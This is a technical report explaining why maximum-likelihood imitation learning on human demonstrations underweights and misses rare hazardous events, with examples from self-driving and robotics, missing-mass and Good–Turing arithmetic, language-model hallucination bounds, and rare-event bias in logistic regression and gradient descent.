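# Why maximum-likelihood training on human demonstrations misses rare events, and what follows for the safety of deployed systems

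## What does maximum-likelihood training on demonstrations do?

Imitation learning methods build an AI system from records of people doing a task. To make a car steer itself, engineers collect recordings of human drivers and fit a model that gives high probability, at each recorded moment, to what the driver did. Robot makers do the same with recordings of people operating robot arms, and language-model developers do it with text. Developers usually fit the model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that makes the recorded behaviour as probable as possible.

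Maximum-likelihood training has a known weakness with rare events. Recordings of human demonstrations contain few dangerous moments, partly because the people in them were avoiding danger, so a system trained on them can be least reliable where mistakes do the most harm. How serious this weakness is, and whether more data or a different kind of training fixes it, depends on what the fitting rule optimises.

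Learning from demonstrations goes back at least to ALVINN, a 1988 driving project at Carnegie Mellon University. Its neural network had a 30-by-32 grid of inputs, five hidden units and 30 outputs. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) report in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that it drove a vehicle across North America. The appeal of demonstrations has changed little since. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that showing a machine how to grasp a cup is easy, while writing down a numerical reward that produces good grasping can be hard.

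### The objective

A *policy* is a rule, here a trained model, that gives a probability to each action in each situation. The standard notation is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. For a car, $s$ might hold the last half-second of camera images, the speed and the planned route, and $a$ might be a steering angle and an acceleration. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions that a person (or a stronger model) took in them. *Behaviour cloning* is maximum-likelihood training of a policy on demonstrations, with no other signal. Given $N$ recorded pairs of situation and action, it looks for the policy that minimises

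$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

*Foundation Models for Decision Making* (Yang, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) gives the same formula as an average over the dataset. With natural logarithms, a recorded action adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 if the probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01.

The formula contains no model of the road, even though the probability of a whole trip depends on the traffic as well as on the driver. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) explains why. The probability of a trip is the product of the probability of the starting situation, the policy's probability for each action, and the probability of each next situation given the last one. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the policy's terms change when the policy changes,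 so the trainer can ignore the rest.

When actions are continuous, engineers often minimise the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions instead. This is also maximum-likelihood training, for a policy whose actions follow a normal distribution with fixed variance centred on its prediction.

### The distribution that the objective targets

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from distribution $p$ to distribution $q$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over draws from $p$. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Below, $d(s)$ is how often the demonstrators meet situation $s$, as a fraction of all the situations they meet, and $\pi_E$ is their policy. Three steps connect this divergence to the formula above.

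1. Start with the divergence from the demonstrators' policy to the model's, averaged over the situations that the demonstrators meet:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d,\; a \sim \pi_E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_E(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\right].$$

2. Split the logarithm into $\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_E(a \mid s)] - \mathbb{E}[\log \pi(a \mid s)]$. The first term does not contain the model, so making the divergence small is the same as making $-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(a \mid s)]$ small.

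3. Nobody knows $d$ or $\pi_E$, so replace the expectation with the average over the $N$ recorded pairs. The result is $L(\pi)$.

Domke's lecture notes, *Probabilistic Learning*, do this algebra for probability distributions in general. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) derives the behaviour-cloning objective from the divergence between whole trajectories.

Rare events are lost in the third step, which replaces the true distribution of what drivers meet and do with the *empirical distribution*. As the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains, the empirical distribution puts probability only on the data points in the training set, and maximising the likelihood of that set is equivalent to minimising the divergence from this distribution. The empirical distribution converges to the true one as $N$ grows, but at any finite $N$ a situation that nobody recorded has weight zero,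 however deadly it is. The total true probability of all unrecorded situations is called the *missing mass*, and it contributes nothing to $L$.

If a policy is stored as a lookup table, the best entry for an action in a given situation is the number of times the demonstrators took that action there, divided by the number of times they were there. For a situation they never visited, this ratio is 0/0, and every possible entry gives the same score. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) defines its divergence only over the states that the expert visited.

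A neural network produces an output even for situations missing from the demonstrations. It uses the same parameters in every situation, so a model that has learned to stop for parked trucks may well stop for a fallen tree. This is often a good defence of behaviour cloning. But if no demonstration includes a fallen tree, the training score doesn't measure whether the model responds to one correctly.

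The direction of the divergence also matters, since KL is not symmetric. Domke notes that it becomes large wherever the data have substantial probability and the model has almost none. The opposite mistake, giving some probability to things people never do, is penalised only through the little probability it takes away from the recorded actions. Osa and colleagues add that fitting a simple model family this way averages over distinct options. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy with a single bell curve over steering angles will centre it on the obstacle. A richer policy with two peaks avoids this error, and many recent driving and robot models use richer policies of this kind.

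### Harm does not appear in the formula

$L$ depends only on the probability that the model assigns to the recorded action. Suppose a model assigns the recorded action probability 0.99 in two situations. The remaining 0.01 goes to drifting a few centimetres within the lane in the first situation and to swerving into oncoming traffic in the second. The loss is about 0.01 in both cases, even though the second error could be fatal.

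How often a situation appears in the data then determines how much errors in it count relative to errors elsewhere. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driving log in which 2% of frames show hard braking. It notes that those frames supply a correspondingly small share of the training signal, although a missed brake is far worse than a slightly imperfect cruise. Raising the probability of the recorded action from 0.900 to 0.909 on all the other frames improves the average by just under 0.01. Letting it fall from 0.90 to 0.55 on every braking frame worsens the average by about the same amount, so the two changes roughly cancel in $L$.

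The moments that matter can also look ordinary. In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) define the criticality of a state as the largest increase in the risk of failing the task that a small, bounded change to the expert's action can cause. They estimated it by training an adversary to nudge a robot's actions. When the robot had to pick up a hammer, criticality peaked as the gripper lined up over the handle, before it had touched anything. A small error there led to a bad grip and a dropped hammer, whereas errors of similar size elsewhere were mostly recoverable. Behaviour cloning gives the frames where the gripper lines up the same weight as every other frame in the demonstration.

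There is a decent argument for leaving harm out of training. Domke contrasts building the harm of each error into training with fitting the probabilities first and considering harm only when making a decision. The second strategy lets the user change the harm assigned to each error later, and it would lose nothing if the fit were perfect. But a cloned policy usually samples an action or takes the most probable one, without considering harm at any stage. The demonstrations alone wouldn't show how harmful each error is either, since they contain what the driver did and not what would have happened otherwise.

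Theory offers some comfort as well. Foster and colleagues proved that if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and the family of candidate policies includes the demonstrator's own, the clone's expected shortfall is at most about

$$\frac{R \,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $R$ the range of total reward that a trip can bring. So behaviour cloning does get reliably better with data. All the harm sits in $R$, however. If the worst outcome is a scratched bumper, a modest $n$ makes the bound reassuring. If the worst outcome is a death, and one counts that as a million times worse, the same assurance takes a million times as many demonstrations. A real policy may do much better than a worst-case bound, but the bound cannot establish that it does.

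### Three meanings of "rare"

People use "rare" to mean different things, and more data does not help equally with all of them. The probability of a recorded state-action pair is $d(s)\,\pi_E(a \mid s)$, so a pair can be rare because the state $s$ is rare or because the demonstrator rarely takes action $a$ in that state.

A **rare situation** has a small $d(s)$, such as a mattress sliding off the truck in front. Most drivers brake when this happens, so the right action is common *given* the situation, but few recordings, or none, contain the situation. In this report, *rare event* always means a situation with a small probability per trip, task or query.

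A **rare correct action in a common situation** has a large $d(s)$ and a small $\pi_E(a \mid s)$. Sudhakar and colleagues describe driving models that stop well but cannot resume. Cars waiting at lights are common in the data, and on nearly every such frame the correct action is to stay put. Very few frames show the car moving off, so a model that never moves off still scores well on most of the frames. The data does contain the correct action here, but the model has to learn the detail, a lamp turning green, that separates those few frames from the rest. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for language models, between whether a model reaches a useful partial text at all and whether it then gives enough probability to the useful next word.

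A **rare bad action by a demonstrator** is a mistake in the record itself. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model it as a mixture,

$$\pi_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu,$$

in which the demonstrator follows a good policy $\pi^*$ most of the time and, with a small probability $\eta$ at each step, acts from some noise distribution $\nu$. A perfect clone of this demonstrator reproduces the mistakes at the same rate. With $\eta$ at one in a thousand and 1,000 steps to a task, about 63% of tasks contain at least one. More recordings of the same demonstrator are a poor cure: Sriraman and colleagues proved that, once $\eta$ is above roughly one over the number of steps, the number of demonstrations needed to match the clean policy grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even for a learner that knows both $\eta$ and $\nu$.

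Rare correct actions and rare bad actions look alike in the counts of demonstrated actions, because people seldom take either in a familiar situation. Developers can suppress the bad ones by having the policy always take its most probable action, but this also stops a driving model from pulling away at a traffic light if it has not learned what green means.

### Whose situations are in the data

Demonstrations are *off-policy data*, meaning that someone other than the learner produced them, so they may not include situations the learner would get itself into. *On-policy data* come from situations that the learner's own actions led to, though an expert can still provide the correct answers. In the interactive setting that Sriraman and colleagues study, the learner acts, and the expert then supplies the action it would have taken at each point the learner reached.

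Zhao and colleagues warn against confusing this distinction with the one between offline and online learning, which concerns whether the dataset is fixed or keeps growing through new interaction. Where the situations come from matters because a policy that steers slightly wrong soon reaches a situation that no careful driver got into. This is one source of *covariate shift*, a difference between the situations in training and those in use.

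### Where developers use it in 2026

Sudhakar and colleagues call imitation the standard approach for end-to-end driving, in which one model turns camera images into a planned path. Their own system, built at Qualcomm and Arriver, is a typical example. Five camera frames covering half a second go into a language model of about 0.6 billion parameters, and a decoder predicts the car's next five seconds as 50 small displacements. Training compares this prediction with the path the human drove. Driving datasets have grown. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 hours of driving in one from 2017 and 310,895 clips in one from 2025. It also describes expert recordings as often noisy and sometimes showing poor driving, and critical events as underrepresented. The other classical approach in the survey is reinforcement learning, which trains a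 policy by trial and error against a reward. Newer systems add generative models that produce synthetic driving scenes.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes the simplest way to train a robot policy, in which a person operates the robot remotely and the policy learns to reproduce the recorded actions. The policy is often a vision-language-action model, which takes images and an instruction as input and outputs movements. Robot datasets can be tiny compared with driving logs. Ciftci and colleagues trained their simulated hammer policy on 20 demonstrations and three other policies on about 1,000 each. Reinforcement learning may follow, but *Physical AI* (2026) advises against treating it as an automatic next step, because trial and error on physical machines is slow, wears out equipment and carries safety risks.

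A language model can be described in the same way, with the text so far as the situation and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. *Supervised fine-tuning*, training on example responses written by people or by a stronger model, is then behaviour cloning, and pretraining on raw text uses the same likelihood objective. Few developers stop after these stages. Zhao and colleagues describe pipelines that go on to train on human preferences, rewards from automatic checkers and the outputs of teacher models. Earlier, the Go program AlphaGo also started from human games before it improved by reinforcement learning. Maximum likelihood is therefore often used in only one stage of a finished system's training, and a fault that shows up in use may have arisen in that stage or a later one, or have survived all of them.

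### A worked case: 1,000,000 trips and 10,000 hazards

An imaginary company clones a driving policy from 1,000,000 recorded trips. The roads hold 10,000 kinds of *hazard*, a rare event in which a wrong action causes serious harm, such as a mattress sliding off a truck or a child running out from behind an ice-cream van. Each kind has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on any given trip, independently of the other kinds and the other trips. Real hazards are far less uniform, since some are fairly common and some have happened once. But the example keeps the *long tail*, a very large number of kinds of rare event whose combined probability is not negligible. The company then puts the policy into a fleet that will drive far more trips than it recorded. The company does not know how many of the 10,000 kinds its recordings contain, or what the policy will do when it meets one of the others.

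## How much does a finite set of demonstrations leave out?

The company with 1,000,000 recorded trips cannot list the hazards missing from its data, but it can work out roughly how many there are. Take one kind of hazard that has probability $p$ per trip. A single trip passes without it with probability $1-p$. If trips are independent, all $n$ of them pass without it with probability

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

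When $p$ is one in a million and $n$ is a million, $np$ equals 1, and the probability that the recordings miss a given kind of hazard is about $e^{-1}$, or 37%. Each kind this rare appears once on average, but about 37% of them never appear, another 37% appear exactly once, and the remaining 26% appear at least twice.

Out of 10,000 kinds of hazard, that leaves about 3,680 with no recording, and the actual number would rarely differ from this by more than 100. Each kind has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on a given trip, so the missing mass is about 0.37% per trip, or one trip in 270. Hazards of all kinds occur on about 1% of trips, so more than a third of the hazards the fleet meets will be of a kind that no recorded driver faced.

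Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, makes the same point with lottery tickets in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. A million Powerball tickets will probably include a $50,000 winner. The odds of winning the grand prize are 1 in 292,201,338, so by the formula above there is a 99.7% chance that none of the million tickets wins it. Anyone who learned the payouts from those tickets alone would conclude that the grand prize doesn't exist. Koopman calls a severe crash an inverse lottery win.

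### Estimating the gap without a list of hazards

The calculation so far used the number of hazards and their probabilities, but a real company knows neither. The *Good–Turing estimate* uses only the recordings to estimate the total probability of the hazards missing from them. It is the number of kinds of hazard that occur exactly once in the data, divided by the number of trips. In the running example, about 3,680 kinds occur exactly once, so the estimate is 0.37%, the correct value.

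Alan Turing devised the method during the Second World War. McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that operators of the German navy's Enigma machine picked three-letter sequences from a book and tended to pick those others had used before, such as an entry at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know the probability that the current sequence was one already seen. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, published the analysis in 1953.

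Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, give a short explanation of why it works. Take one trip out of the data and check whether its hazard appears in any of the others. It fails to appear exactly when that kind occurred once. Do this for every trip in turn, and the share of trips that would have been new to a company holding the other 999,999 is the share of one-offs. In symbols, with $G_n$ for the estimate and $M_n$ for the missing mass after $n$ samples,

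$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1} = \mathbb{E}[M_{n-1}].$$

The estimate is therefore right on average, apart from a difference of one trip, which McAllester and Schapire show is worth at most $1/n$.

Being right on average doesn't guarantee that it is close for a particular dataset. McAllester and Schapire proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$M_n \le G_n + (2\sqrt2+\sqrt3)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{n}}.$$

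For a million trips and 95% confidence, the added term is 0.92 percentage points. The company could then promise only that the missing mass is below 1.29% per trip, which is useless when all the hazards together come to 1%. McAllester and Ortiz (2003) improved on this bound in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, quote the improved bound, which is that the chance of the missing mass exceeding its average by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}$. At the same settings, $\varepsilon$ is 0.17 percentage points, before adding the error of the estimate itself.

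Both margins shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and no estimator can make its worst-case error shrink faster. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case mean squared error of Good–Turing is about $0.61/n$, and no method can guarantee less than $0.25/n$. For a million trips, these are typical errors of 0.08 and 0.05 percentage points. Suppose the company cares most about a group of deadly hazards with a combined probability of one in ten million per trip. It would need 100 trillion trips to reduce an error of $1/\sqrt n$ to that size.

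These guarantees are pessimistic because they must hold for every distribution, including ones where a large share of trips bring something new. In the running example, hazards occur on only 1% of trips, so the estimate's typical error is smaller, about 0.01 percentage points, and the company's 0.37% would be quite accurate. But a million trips will most likely contain none of the hazards in the deadly group, in which case the estimate for that group will be zero.

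Mossel and Ohannessian also proved that no estimator can get the missing mass right *in relative terms* for every distribution. They construct pairs of distributions whose missing masses have a ratio of 7 to 5 but which, with a small but fixed probability, produce identical samples. When that happens, any estimator gives the same answer for both and so must be wrong about at least one. These distributions have light tails, with probabilities that roughly halve from one step to the next. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) likewise finds that Good–Turing fails mainly when tails are very light. When the tail is heavy, the relative error does shrink with more data. This helps only partly for driving, because the missing mass itself shrinks most slowly when tails are heavy.

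### Equal hazards and a long tail

With ten times as many recordings, $np$ rises to 10 and the chance of missing a given hazard drops to $e^{-10}$, about 0.005%, so the company would expect to miss less than one of the 10,000 kinds of hazard. If real roads were like this, the company could solve the problem by recording more.

That favorable result depends on all kinds of hazard being equally likely. Suppose instead that we rank the kinds from most to least common, and that the chance that a hazard is of the $i$-th kind is $p_i = c\,i^{-b}$, for some constant $c$ and some $b$ above 1. Let $n$ be the number of recorded hazards.

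1. The data contain nearly all the kinds with $p_i$ well above $1/n$ and hardly any of those well below it.

2. Setting $c\,i^{-b} = 1/n$ puts the boundary at rank $i^* = (cn)^{1/b}$.

3. The total probability beyond that rank is about

$$\int_{i^*}^{\infty} c\,x^{-b}\,dx = \frac{c}{b-1}\,(i^*)^{1-b},$$

which is proportional to $n^{-(1-1/b)}$.

At $b = 1.25$ the exponent is $-0.2$, so cutting the missing mass to a tenth takes 100,000 times as much data. The same cut takes 100 times as much data at $b = 2$ and 100 billion times as much at $b = 1.1$.

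For each of the two cases, the table shows the share of hazards encountered in deployment that are of a kind absent from the recordings. Both cases assume that 1% of trips involve a hazard.

| Recorded trips | 10,000 equally likely kinds | Long tail with $b = 1.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 17% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 11% |
| 100 million | practically 0 | 7% |
| 1 billion | practically 0 | 4% |
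| 100 billion | practically 0 | 1.7% |

At a million trips, the long tail looks like the better case because many of its hazards are common ones already in the recordings. Beyond that, more recordings bring little further progress. At $b = 1.25$, about 80% of the recorded kinds of hazard have only one example, however large the dataset grows.

However, a power law assumes an endless number of kinds of hazard, and the real number may be finite. If there were only 10,000 kinds, the decline would speed up once the recordings reached the rarest of them. The value 1.25 is also only an illustration. Koopman's own 2018 slide on the subject has a question mark in its heading, "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)".

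### Fixing surprises one at a time

A developer could try to close the gap by driving until something goes wrong, fixing it and driving on. Suppose every fix works and covers exactly the kind of event that prompted it. The failure rate left after $n$ miles is then the missing mass after $n$ miles, so the same long-tail calculation applies to debugging.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, considers how much a billion miles of testing would improve a vehicle that starts with one unsafe surprise per million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each comes up every 100 million miles, so the engineers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each comes up every 100 billion miles, so the engineers see about 1% of them, and fixing those improves the rate to one surprise per 1.01 million miles.

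Both tests produce about 1,000 surprises, so engineers have to look at how many are repeats to tell a vehicle that is nearly fixed from one that has barely improved. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, almost every surprise near the end of the test is of a kind seen before. With 100,000 kinds, about 99% of the surprises are of a kind seen only once, and by a Good–Turing estimate nearly all the remaining risk comes from kinds the engineers haven't seen.

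In the blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), which introduces a position paper on the problem, Koopman warns that a heavy tail could make it "impossible to use a simplistic drive/fail/fix development process" to reach acceptable safety. The missing mass of any fixed distribution eventually goes to zero, but roads change while engineers work, and if new kinds of hazard keep arriving, the failure rate can level off above zero. Fixes can also fail. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a *Wired* report from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. Koopman now says that catching *enough* of these cases is easily a decade away, if developers can reach that goal at all.

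*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, gives a reason to expect so many kinds of rare failure. If a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact to cause a failure, the post counts $100^6$, or a trillion, possible sources of failure. This is an overcount because it includes the same six subsystems in different orders. There are about 1.2 billion distinct groups of six, still far too many to patch individually. One commenter objected that a large number of possible failures doesn't make them likely, and that actual failures of self-driving cars tended to look simpler, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one.

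Commenters also criticized the post's opening example, a fire insurer whose claims follow a power law so heavy-tailed that the expected loss is infinite. Preventing 95% of the fires, all of them smaller ones, leaves it infinite. But an insurer's liability is capped, and so is the harm from one car crash. The post's author accepted this and based the argument on the number of different rare events instead. If harm is capped at $H$, the expected harm per trip from unrecorded hazards is at most $H$ times the missing mass. This bound is finite, but it falls only as fast as the missing mass, so at $b = 1.25$ a tenfold reduction still takes 100,000 times the data.

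A better objection is that many kinds of event share one correct response. One comment under the post notes that human drivers have backup rules, such as "don't hit things", that don't depend on identifying the thing. Suppose the 10,000 hazards in the running example fall into 100 families of 100, with one right response for each family. Each family then comes up about once in 10,000 trips. A million recordings contain around 100 examples of a given family, and the chance that they contain none is $e^{-100}$, so the recordings almost certainly include every family.

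The missing mass therefore depends on how the company sorts situations into kinds. It is 100% if the company distinguishes situations so finely that every trip is unique, and close to zero if it lumps all obstacles together. A sensible rule is to count two situations as the same kind when a policy that has learned to handle one would also handle the other, but then the missing mass depends on the policy as well as on the road.

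Some hazards are also hard to group. Koopman describes a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, and a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. In the first case, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and then go. In the second, it should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. The two scenes look nearly the same, and each contains only a person, a pole and a sign. Any decent dataset covers these objects separately.

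### The same arithmetic in language models

Language models *hallucinate*, or produce plausible falsehoods, and Kalai and Vempala trace part of this to the missing mass. They consider *arbitrary* facts, which no rule predicts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. They assume that the training data contain no errors and that each document states at most one such fact. They also assume that the model is *calibrated*, meaning that statements it gives the same probability occur on average with that probability in the text it was trained to imitate.

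Now suppose that 20% of the true distribution lies on facts absent from the training data. A calibrated model has to put roughly 20% of its own output on statements it never saw. Nothing in the data separates the true ones from the false, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% lands on falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala proved, under a regularity assumption that makes all unseen statements equally likely to be true on average, that with probability at least 99%

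$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge G_n - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n},$$

where $G_n$ is the Good–Turing share of facts seen exactly once. They also describe a nearly calibrated model whose rate is no higher than $G_n$, so the bound can't be improved by much in general.

The result covers less than the paper's title suggests. It sets no such minimum for facts that appear many times, including references to most published books and articles, or for systematic facts like which of two numbers is larger. Invented references must therefore have some other cause, and the paper suggests limited model capacity.

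*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". In one example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. According to the paper, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The formal bound subtracts, among other terms, $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt N$ for $N$ training examples. This term is about 12 percentage points at a million examples and half a point at a billion, so the theorem gives a useful bound only for very large datasets.

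The paper also connects calibration to maximum-likelihood training. Its measure of miscalibration equals the slope of the training loss when one scales up the probabilities of all statements that the model rates above a certain threshold. If the slope isn't zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment will end up close to calibrated by this measure. Kalai and colleagues reject the view that every language model must hallucinate, because later training can undo this calibration, and a system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates.

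Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, calibration and a large missing mass together force innovation, and innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. One of the earlier bounds weakened as the dataset grew, which left some hope that a large enough corpus would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava removed that dependence without adding assumptions. More text still reduces the missing mass, and so the amount of innovation that calibration requires. But if the model still produces statements outside its corpus, some of them will very probably be false.

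### How far the theorems apply to hazards

The same counting method works for driving if the recorded trips resemble future trips. Good–Turing estimates how much is missing from the recordings that further data from the same source would contain. Koopman mentions high-visibility vests, which are common on the road but absent from the data of a company that avoids construction zones. Counting the events that appear only once in those recordings would not reveal the omission. Trips also cluster by city, season and weather, so a million trips can contain less variety than a million independent draws.

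The assumption that facts are arbitrary mostly fails, because what a policy learns about one obstacle often helps with others, whereas knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. Some driving knowledge is nearly arbitrary, though. Koopman's examples include parking chairs and the "Pittsburgh left", local customs that a newcomer could hardly work out from physics. The theorems also require far more wrong answers than right ones. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one (ignoring leap years), but when a driver has to slow down, many different rates are usually acceptable.

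Calibration matters less for a driving policy than for a language model writing freely. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, the model itself produces the unfamiliar statements, and its calibration determines how often. A driving policy meets unfamiliar situations produced by traffic, and it meets them at the rate of the missing mass however well calibrated it is. Kalai and colleagues have a version of their theorem without the calibration term, for multiple-choice questions with exactly one right answer and no option to abstain. A fast-moving car is closer to that case, since even doing nothing is an action with consequences.

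The missing mass is therefore roughly a lower bound on a calibrated model's error rate for arbitrary facts, but an upper bound on the rate of errors from unrecorded kinds of hazard. In the running example, unrecorded hazards cause errors on at most 0.37% of trips, or about 0.04% if the policy handles nine in ten of those encounters correctly. Errors on hazards that the recordings do contain add to this rate.

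## Are rare events learned once they are in the data?

The million recorded trips contain about 6,320 of the 10,000 kinds of hazard, and more than half of those appear only once. Theorists disagree about whether a single recording of a driver braking for a mattress is enough to make the policy brake for the next one. They disagree partly because they make different assumptions about the *optimiser*, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters during training.

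An event contributes its frequency times its loss to the average loss, so a single hazard contributes far less than hard braking did at 2% of frames. If each trip counts as one decision and the policy gives the recorded braking a probability of 0.01, one such trip in a million adds 0.0000046 to the average. Raising the probability of the recorded action from 0.900000 to 0.900004 on all the other trips would cancel that increase. At the same loss per event, the roughly 10,000 recorded hazard events together add 0.046.

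A rare hazard's tiny weight in the training loss does no harm if the policy can fit the hazard without fitting other situations worse. In a lookup table, the best entry for the mattress is the same whether mattresses turn up on one trip in ten or one in a million. The weight matters when the hazard shares parameters with common situations and competes with them, or when training ends before the slow parts of the fit have converged.

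### Rare outcomes in logistic regression

Political scientists faced a simpler version of this problem when they tried to predict wars. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) describes a dataset of 303,814 records, each covering one pair of countries in one year. The two countries were at war in only 1,042 of them. Researchers usually analyze such data with logistic regression, which models the log-odds of an event as a weighted sum of explanatory variables and fits the weights by maximum likelihood. King and Zeng showed that logistic regression can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events, even with thousands of observations.

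Suppose war becomes more likely as some measure of tension rises. Data on thousands of peaceful pairs of countries show quite accurately how high tension can go without a war. But if the data include only a handful of wars, the lowest tension among them is usually well above the lowest at which war can break out. The fitted boundary between war and peace is therefore too high, and the model gives too little probability to wars at moderate tension.

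For a model with one explanatory variable whose weight is already known, King and Zeng approximate the bias in the intercept as

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_0 - \beta_0] \approx \frac{\bar\pi - 0.5}{n\,\bar\pi(1-\bar\pi)},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average probability of the event and $n$ the number of observations. When $\bar\pi$ is small, this is close to $-1/(2n\bar\pi)$, or minus one divided by twice the number of events. With five events the estimated odds come out about 10% too low, and with fifty about 1% too low, however many non-events surround them.

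The effect can be larger when the model must estimate the other weights too. In simulations with 20,000 observations and about 30 events, King and Zeng estimated how much the risk increased between two typical values of the explanatory variable. The true increase was roughly 640%, and the estimates from their corrected method and the ordinary one differed by 53.5 percentage points on average. Part of that difference comes from allowing for uncertainty about the weights rather than from correcting bias. Their preferred correction includes this allowance, which lowers the typical squared error but adds some bias.

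A logistic regression with an intercept always produces probabilities whose average equals the observed frequency in the data, so it does not underestimate the overall rate of events. In King and Zeng's simulations the intercept was too low and the slope too steep, so the model predicted the right total number of events but gave some cases too high a probability and others too low. A driving model could likewise predict as much hard braking overall as its training data contain, but too little in a particular kind of situation.

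*When Bayes goes bad* (2026) attributes the bias to an interaction between rarity and the amount of data, and notes that adding parameters can cause it by leaving less data for each parameter. The usual rule of thumb is 10 to 20 events per variable, or up to 50 when the analyst also selects the variables. No neural network has nearly that many examples of a rare hazard per parameter. But these rules come from small regressions, and a network does not use its hundreds of millions of parameters as independent weights, so the rules indicate the direction of the error but not its size.

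*Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proves that, for large datasets, the error of the fitted weights shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_1}$, where $n_1$ is the number of events, regardless of the total number of observations. About 100 events reduce the error to a tenth of what one event's worth of information would give. If the event happens once in a million trips, collecting 100 events takes about 100 million trips, and an event ten times rarer takes ten times as many. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) extends the result to smooth nonlinear models. So for an exact maximum-likelihood fit of a model of the right form, the data needed to reach a given error grow as $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of the event. Both results concern rare outcomes, such as whether a driver will brake hard, and neither covers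 an optimiser that only approaches the best fit.

### Signal and noise in gradient descent

The most pessimistic estimate comes from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, an opinion piece published by Mobileye, the driving-technology company that Shashua co-founded. They consider *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which takes one example at a time and moves each parameter a small step in the direction that makes that example more probable.

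In the imaginary dataset, one common type of example makes up 90% of the data, and the rest is a long tail of rare ones. The common example has two equally correct labels, as when a driver could reasonably pass on either side, and each recording shows one of them at random. Each rare example has a single correct label. The network has one hidden layer and inputs with $d$ dimensions. To learn a given rare example, it has to adjust one of its weights in a particular direction.

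1. The rare example appears with probability $p$. Each time, it pushes the weight the same way, because its label never changes. After $T$ steps the pushes add up to a signal of about $pT$.

2. The common example appears on nearly every step. Even a network that already predicts its two labels perfectly, at 50% each, gets a push one way or the other from whichever label the recording shows. The pushes average zero but add up like a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows as $\sqrt T$. Only about $1/\sqrt d$ of each push falls along the direction that matters, so the accumulated noise is about $\sqrt{T/d}$.

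3. The ratio of signal to noise is

$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}} = p\sqrt{Td}.$$

It reaches 1 only when $T$ is about

$$T \gtrsim \frac{1}{d\,p^2}.$$

For a one-in-a-million event and $d = 1{,}000$, this comes to a billion steps. The event occurs once in the first million steps on average, but the signal is then 1 and the noise about 32. After a billion steps the event has occurred about 1,000 times, and the signal and noise are both about 1,000.

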